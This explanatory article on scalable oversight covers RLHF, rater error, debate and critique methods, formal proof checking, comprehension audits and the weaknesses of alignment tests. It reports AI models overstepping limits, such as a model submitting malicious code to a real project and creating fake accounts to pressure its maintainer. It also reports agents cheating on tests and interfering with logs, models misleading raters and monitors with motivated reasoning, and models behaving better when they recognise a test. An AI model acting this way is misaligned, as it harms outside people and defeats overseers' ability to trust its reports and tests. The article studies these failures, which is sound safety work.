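# Testing scalable oversight before AI surpasses human ability

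## What is scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in a way that keeps working when those systems outperform their supervisors. Supervision means giving a model labels, rewards or critiques to learn from. The overseer is the person or model that judges or trains another model, and the ability gap is how much more capable the overseen model is than its overseer on a given task. Researchers have proposed several oversight methods, which are specific procedures for supervising across that gap. These methods are hard to test because an overseer that cannot judge a model's answers also cannot easily judge whether the supervision succeeded.

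### How developers steer models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, which gives it many skills but little tendency to do what a user asks. To make it follow requests, they mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that human raters score highly.

The modern version comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. Nobody could watch everything the system did in training, so a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices and supplied the rewards in between. It gives each moment of a clip a score. If R is a clip's total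 score, the predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the person's choices. With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone having to write a formula for one.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the technique to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote examples of good responses for the model to imitate and then ranked the model's own responses. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred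 the result to the original GPT-3 even when the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model mostly to the stated preferences of their labelers and of themselves. They also measured success mainly by labelers' ratings, along with some automatic benchmarks. Mistakes that the labelers could not see would therefore tend to be missed in both training and evaluation.

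Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, still describe RLHF as the predominant approach, but developers also use other sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria. Another model scores the response on each criterion, and the weighted sum becomes the reward. A machine then does the judging, but it still has to judge well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but still describes rubrics as strongly dependent on the quality of whatever does the checking.

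### What the ratings assume

Training a model on human ratings works only if the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, though they don't have to be able to produce good ones themselves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than achieving it. For example, many people who could never write a good novel can recognise one. So human ratings can train a model somewhat beyond the raters' own skill, by an amount that depends on the task.

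*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives an example where the assumption fails. If a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, a human rater could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. The rater can still score the output, and training will still use those scores.

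The effect of rating errors depends on their kind. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* distinguishes random noise from systematic mistakes, and treats systematic mistakes that a model can learn to exploit as the hardest case. It compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher. Such a student may learn to write the answers that get high marks, including answers the student can see are wrong. Similarly, a model that can predict its raters' mistakes may get more reward by matching those mistakes than by being right.

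### Alignment and capability

A model trained on bad ratings may still be competent, which is one reason researchers distinguish alignment from capability. Leike and colleagues describe alignment broadly, as behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives a narrower, testable definition. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as some extra training on good examples, gets it to perform well. The intuition is that the model must already have had most of the skill. If such a model does the task badly when simply asked, it is misaligned on that task.

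Their example is medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. Its answer to a plain question may draw on either. If a modest amount of training would make the model give sound advice reliably, its bad answers come from misalignment in this sense rather than ignorance.

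The definition covers only one task at a time and leaves out motives, so a model that performs well when asked but badly when unobserved would still satisfy it. It also poses a difficulty for scalable oversight, because bringing out the hidden capability takes good examples, and someone has to be able to tell which examples are good.

### How the term changed its meaning

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists it among five research problems (the abstract calls it "scalable supervision"). The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Users don't have time to do this for every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the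 user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on both. One remedy the paper discusses is to show the robot its true reward on only a small share of attempts and let it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward. The user can judge whether an office is clean but has limited attention to give, which the paper calls a limited "oversight budget".

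The 2017 backflip experiment belongs to the same line of thought, since its human overseer gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. In 2018, several of the same researchers turned to tasks where more hours of human oversight might not help. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate the behaviour they want on the easiest tasks, can only judge it on harder ones, and need help even to judge it on tasks that are harder still. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls the hardest tasks "beyond human scale" and mentions setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

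By 2022 the meaning of the term had shifted too. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, define the problem as giving feedback on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. Bowman and colleagues define it as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Both papers cite the 2016 paper for the term, although the scarce resource in their definitions is the overseer's ability. Researchers now usually use the term in this later sense. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, applies it to the reliable supervision of systems whose capabilities may exceed those of "a human (or otherwise weak)" evaluator.

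The two senses are related because extra time can partly make up for a lack of ability. A specialist with a week can check work that a contractor with ten minutes cannot. A forum post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, builds on this by treating the problem as one of degree, which depends on how much oversight developers can afford per action. If powerful models turn out to learn from fewer examples, developers could spend far more on each label. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also combines the two senses by applying the term to tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation.

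Reviewers' attention has meanwhile become scarce again. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before its difficulty does. More reviewers or better sampling could ease this serious problem, but neither would help an overseer who reads the work closely and still cannot tell whether it is right.

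### The main families of method

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who wins. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below a huge number, and the other disputes the figure. The first must give a count for each half of the range, and the second points to the half where the count is wrong. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether that number is prime.

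AI critique is a simpler method, in which a model lists the faults in another model's output, or in its own, and the overseer uses the list to rate that output. Saunders and colleagues tried this on summaries, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tried it on computer code. Critique should help if faults are easier to confirm than to find, but a critic can also invent faults and mislead the overseer.

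Another family of methods splits a task into parts that someone can check. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, applies the idea to evaluation. To judge an AI-written novel, a user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar or assess the prose, each trained with human feedback on its narrower job. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' small mistakes grow into larger ones at the next level.

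In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels, without improving the supervisor, and hope that the model will outperform it. Burns and colleagues reason that a strong model may already have the relevant knowledge, so the labels only need to elicit it. They distinguish their approach from scalable oversight, by which they mean improving the supervision itself, while Anthropic uses the term for both. The wider usage is convenient here because the same experiments can compare the two approaches.

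None of these is an established tool yet. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) looks at debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step scoring of a model's reasoning, and finds it premature to rank them for AI agents in real use. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a leading lab using such protocols in production. Pfau's talk on the UK institute's alignment work, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, starts from the premise that existing methods are inadequate, even setting aside the possibility that models deceive their overseers.

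### Two questions that people confuse

Research on scalable oversight is about whether a method works for aligning models or for checking whether they are aligned. This is a separate question from whether a particular model is aligned. People confuse the two questions because both involve judging whether a model's outputs are good.

A critique method succeeds if it exposes errors that the rater would have missed, even if the model is badly misaligned. A model may also behave well under a useless method because it would have behaved well anyway. For this reason, Bowman and colleagues see an advantage in debate. A debater on the wrong side has to make the best case for a false answer, so even a normally helpful model will produce the misleading arguments that the method has to withstand.

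An alignment test is any evaluation meant to show whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. But the test is itself a method, and its results can be wrong.

Researchers score a method against reference answers, which they know to be right and hide from the overseer during the experiment. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in model-written code and record each one, so they could count how many a critic caught. Bowman and colleagues propose having experts do the scoring or, as a cheaper option, using exam questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues kept correct labels for their tasks, which a footnote says they did for scientific purposes. They write that such labels will not be available for tasks that a superhuman model can solve and no human can evaluate.

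## Why might people fail to check systems more capable than themselves?

Raters may lack the knowledge to judge a more capable system's output, or there may be too much output for them to read. Outside an experiment, nobody has reference answers, so developers have to rely on the raters' judgments. The concern is that raters will approve more faulty work as systems become more capable, and that training will then teach the model to produce more of it.

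### From a missed error to a trained habit

Recent mathematics offers an extreme example of both problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, but her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reports in *The Mathocalypse* that she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She partly blamed bad writing, but she also called the central construction "alien craziness", and a rater without her training could not have begun to check the proof.

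Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that an AI proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came with 17.4 million lines of formal code. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days to finish it. Most outputs that people rate are far shorter, but raters also have far less time, and three minutes can be too little to read a long document in full.

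A missed error does more harm in training than in ordinary use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty, and a rater approves all the sound ones. A rater who catches 90% of the faulty answers approves 5 of them, and one who catches 40% approves 30. Even then, only about 3% of the approved answers are faulty, which may seem tolerable.

But training rewards whatever the rater approves. It penalizes the model for the 20 faults that the second rater caught and rewards it for the 30 that passed, as if those answers were correct. Perhaps the 20 were visible slips, such as sums that don't add up, and the 30 were confident claims about a subject the rater doesn't know. The model learns to avoid the slips. If the easiest way is to make confident false claims instead, it will still give 50 faulty answers, but all of them will pass. Approval rises from 98% to 100% while accuracy stays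 at 95%, and a developer who tracks approval sees an improvement.

The strength of this incentive depends on the task. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and m the share of wrong answers that the rater misses. Then

approval = p + (1 − p) × m

Raising accuracy (p) by one percentage point adds 1 − m points to approval, and raising persuasiveness (m) by one point adds 1 − p. So a gain in persuasiveness raises approval more than an equal gain in accuracy whenever m is larger than p. In the example, p is 95% and m is 60%, so a gain in accuracy raises approval eight times as much. If the same rater judges a harder task, which the model gets right only 30% of the time, a gain in persuasiveness raises approval more.

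The formula leaves out how hard each improvement is to learn. A model that can easily find the right answer may just give it, and more capable models can do this more often. The danger is greatest on tasks where the model often fails and the rater rarely notices.

### An experiment and a failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks had reference answers, so the researchers could tell when a rater was wrong.

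Researchers used RLHF to train small language models of the time. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a website that compares chatbots. For programs, they gave a reward if the code passed the two simplest tests available, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests of their own.

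Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The outputs were about as accurate after RLHF as before, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, and the raters became worse at judging whether an output was correct.

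| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

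The trained models' faults were harder to see. When the reading model argued for a wrong answer, it invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote tangled code that failed many of the official tests but passed the ones raters made up on the spot. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so their carelessness does not explain the result. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled raters far less often.

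Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received none of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the formula, p could hardly change, so approval could rise mainly through m.

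Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original effect to the missing text, but one of their own checks shows that missing text alone was not enough to produce it. When they kept the newer model and cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

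The replication covers one of the three set-ups and does not repeat the human study. The programming result is less in doubt. The software had also cut about a third of the programming problems, but *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, states that its writers would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

The forum version also includes a reply from the original team, who say that training software commonly cuts long texts and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a rater with no time to check a long article. The second point has some merit, since such raters exist. But the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the missing text, so its figures are poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

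The original runs are better evidence about what can happen when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the truth, since both lacked the passage. In the corrected run, both had it. A superhuman model would have knowledge that its judge lacked, so a closer test would give the passage to the model alone. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they write that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

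### When checking is easier than finding

Many problems are extremely hard to solve but easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if an AI supplies a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a moment, even if the person who asked has no idea how the AI found them.

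The P versus NP problem is, informally, whether everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute (Computational Complexity, *Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026). It remains open, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that the answer is no. If he is right, there are tasks where people can reliably check answers they had no practical way to find.

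A result from November 2026 is an extreme example of this. To compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers, you pick one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible way of picking. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign in front of half the products. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

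The number of products increases very quickly as the grid grows. The determinant has shortcuts, in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size. Since the late 1970s, theorists had conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, a claim known as VP ≠ VNP. On 23 November, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of the claim, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the most important of the year in the field for now.

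Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Aaronson thinks this certifies them well beyond what a mathematics journal normally demands. According to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's proof fills 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean, and no human mathematician had read through it about a day after its release. Because of the Lean check, people could rely on the theorem before anyone had followed the argument.

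People have accepted a result whose proof they had neither found nor read. To do so, they needed a precise statement, a checker they trusted and some confidence that the statement meant what they thought it did. This is a serious objection to the idea that oversight must fail once an AI surpasses its overseers.

### What a formal check leaves open

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, regards this as the real issue, more than bugs in Lean itself.

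*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes an AI system that sometimes gave formally correct proofs of statements weaker than the intended theorem. Some of these statements assumed something the theorem was supposed to derive, and others relied on definitions too narrow to include every case the theorem should have covered.

The reasoning can also change when an argument is translated into Lean. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT a faulty argument for a true statement and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used different reasoning. The proof passed Lean's check, but this was no evidence that the user's argument worked.

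People can catch many of these problems if they look. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes tests to run on AI-written code before relying on it. According to the post, nobody had yet run them systematically on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Going without a formal check is also risky. Three of those papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

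For VP ≠ VNP, people have little left to check. The definitions are decades old and Fortnow sets them out in a few paragraphs, so many mathematicians can compare them with the Lean version. But a claim such as "this software is safe" has no standard definition, and whoever writes one may leave out an important danger.

Even an exact claim may be hard to check if it says that something does not exist. If an AI lists 300 people who are all friends with one another, a person can check the list, but nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm that no such group exists. Assurances about safety are often claims of this second kind, such as that a program contains no hidden way in or that a plan has no serious flaw.

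Much of what people want from AI has no formal statement that a proof checker such as Lean could verify. Suppose an AI draws up a plan to merge two hospitals. A reviewer can check the arithmetic and perhaps the staffing rules. But whether patients will do better depends on forecasts that may take years to test, and whether shorter waits are worth a longer drive for rural patients depends on what people value. An expert reviewer might still spot a bad plan more easily than write a good one, but that relies on judgement, which can be wrong in ways a model could learn to exploit.

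Checking also takes time, even when people can find the answer. The students in the programming experiment could run each program and write their own tests, but they still misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before RLHF. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the reference answers for the reading questions, while raters with three minutes got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

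### Letting AI do the checking

When people can't keep up, the obvious remedy is to have another model do the checking. Some developers already depend on this. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, posting as roon, who writes of having "really no choice but to ask another astra" (one of OpenAI's models) to read a model's output. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

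A second model adds speed and knowledge to the checking, but its errors may be systematic. For example, language models acting as judges tend to favour their own output over comparable work by people or other models.

A judge's preference for writing like its own is a systematic error, which is the most damaging kind in training. If such a judge supplied the rewards, a model could raise its score by imitating the judge's style, and better work in an unfamiliar style would score lower. Adding copies of the judge would not help, because they would share the preference, and averaging many raters' votes removes errors only to the extent that the raters err independently.

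The bias concerns models that judge their own output, so it does not rule out AI checking in general. A developer could use a judge from another company, though different companies' models may still share errors. It could also hide from the judge which model wrote each answer, or have the model point out faults for a person to confirm. Separate experiments test whether AI critics help human raters do this. Testing a judge for bias also requires knowing which work is better without relying on that judge, which gets harder as the work exceeds what people can assess.

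### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues focus instead on the people, and their October 2026 proposal would make human understanding a condition for continuing AI research and development. The proposal responds to a change in how laboratories work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well than those who did not.

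In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to produce their answers. Each important aspect of the design, the code and the process that led to them must have at least one contributor who understands it thoroughly. If the contributors fail, the company must hold back any system that depends on the work until they fill the gap in their understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything.

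Auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail, then n audits chosen at random will find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Both figures depend on failures being independent, and they give the chance of detecting a problem, not of finding every instance.

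The scheme has limits that matter for more capable systems. Contributors don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands, so a team could pass the audit while knowing little about what its model has learned to pursue. The auditors also need enough expertise to recognise a poor explanation, so the original difficulty remains in a milder form.

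Still, an audit addresses a problem laboratories already have, and it can reveal that nobody understands a piece of work while some experts still could. If no expert could understand the work, the team would fail the audit and be unable to fix its gap in understanding, and under the proposed rules anything that depended on the work would stay unreleased.

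## Why might today's alignment tests stop working?

A team can understand exactly how it built a model and still not know how the model will behave. Developers and outside testers use alignment tests to look for misbehaviour, and they still find plenty of it. But a badly aligned model can also pass these tests, and this may happen more often as models become more capable.

### What the tests consist of

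Many tests give a model a simulated job, with an assignment, some files and tools, and a chance to do something its developers would object to. OpenAI built one such test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security exercise in July 2026. The test sets a difficult or impossible task and measures how often the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. UK AISI has tested models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would try to sabotage safety research.

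Other tests use a second model to run the conversation. In Petri, an automated auditing tool, an auditor model receives a description of a situation, plays the people the tested model deals with, and makes up the results of the tested model's commands. An audit can run for dozens of turns, and no command reaches a real computer.

Testers also monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Other models do much of this reading because there is far too much for people to read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It monitors everything that this model and similar ones do inside the company, including their chains of thought, and runs an alignment evaluation on each model before staff can use it.

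### When the grader gets it wrong

Each of these tests needs a person, a program or another model to judge whether the behaviour was acceptable. Human graders can make the same mistakes as the people who supply rewards in training. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, points out that developers can reward only behaviour and reasoning that look good, whether or not they are good. Test scores are limited in the same way, because a grader can pass behaviour that only looks acceptable.

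Reading a model's chain of thought ought to help a grader, because it can show why the model did something, but the model can also write a bad excuse that the grader may accept. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how this might happen. The institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, where the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. According to UK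 AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute found out because its security team noticed unusual data transfers, not through an alignment test.

During the run, the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined how it reached that conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the invalid justifications they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

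The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was finishing the task. The excuse may mislead a monitor that reads it. They write that in a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

A grader also depends on records that a capable model may be able to influence. Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation group METR, told a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, including by trying to interfere with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that some models now help debug the software that tests them. A misaligned model in that role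 could sabotage its own test, though the example is not a known case of this.

Monitors also need to be able to read a model's reasoning. At the same hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said developers could train other models to interpret such reasoning, but called this "a very brittle solution".

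### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. In an early report from March 2025, Apollo Research (2025) showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet a transcript of a test and asked what the conversation was for. The model almost always identified it as a test of alignment, but it seldom brought this up unprompted. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate of unprompted mentions at 1–2% for that model, but at 20.6% for some later experimental models.

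Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. Hobbhahn also reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness that it was being tested, and decreased when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It suggests that some models had been getting better scores because they recognised the test.

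Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test, and in October 2025 Anthropic and Apollo interpreted such remarks differently. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic still considered its safety assessment sound, but took the remarks as an "urgent sign" that it needed more realistic scenarios. Apollo, which had tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested had contributed to the low rate of deception it measured.

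A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings as well as its written output. They could look for signs of test awareness in its internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The same uncertainty applies to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls it its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its permitted scope far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the test that followed the Hugging Face incident. But the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's safety, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It adds that readers should weigh the results alongside OpenAI's findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring. The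 improvement could come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both.

### The replays of the July incident

UK AISI used the July incident to study this problem in more detail. Järviniemi and colleagues first recreated the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Models on long tasks often work from a summary of what they have done so far, so the researchers could edit the summary and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's commands.

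The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. After an average of about four edits, Mythos 5 would more often than not say, when the researchers asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task without being asked, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

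Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked under conditions in which they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their behavior casts doubt on any alignment test that asks a model what it would consider acceptable. The size of the gap depends on the wording of the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

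The second experiment was broader, with 100 simulated security exercises and eight models. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. They also read the reasoning of models that refrained.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
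| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked difficult to carry out, so it might attack more often where an attack is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or outside its task.

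Anthropic's models appear to improve sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, but it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore write that they cannot confidently credit the decline in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the decline.

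An alignment test may also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use. A model that thinks it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that suspects only that its surroundings are fake may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks don't exist. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for every other model.

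Models' ability to recognise tests may help explain why two tests for the same kind of fault ranked two models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's own test of whether models exceed their permitted scope, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In UK AISI's test, Sol did so 7% of the time and Astra 32%. Astra may have attacked more often in UK AISI's test because it thought nothing there was real, or it may have recognised the purpose of OpenAI's test and behaved well. The scenarios also differed, which could account for the whole discrepancy. Until somebody separates these explanations, neither test gives a good estimate of how often Astra would overstep in real work.

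### How recognition weakens a clean record

Simple statistics show how much recognition can matter. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n.

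Now suppose the model recognises 800 of the trials and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do elsewhere. Those 800 successes provide no information about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. Only the other 200 do, so the limit rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. If the model kept recognising four out of five trials, the developer would need about 5,000 in total to bring the limit back to 0.3%. If the model recognises every trial, the record sets no limit, because a model that misbehaved every time outside a test would have the same record.

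The developer also has to know which trials the model recognised. If its chain of thought reveals this in only 600 of the 800 cases, the developer will count 400 trials as informative and calculate a limit of about 0.7%, half the correct figure.

The trials that models don't recognise as tests may be unrepresentative too. When UK AISI ran real tasks through its test software, models could not reliably tell them from the original deployment data, but scenarios written to test safety were still somewhat recognisable. Tests that strongly tempt a model to misbehave may therefore be easier to recognise than ordinary work. If so, the unrecognised trials would mostly be those with little temptation.

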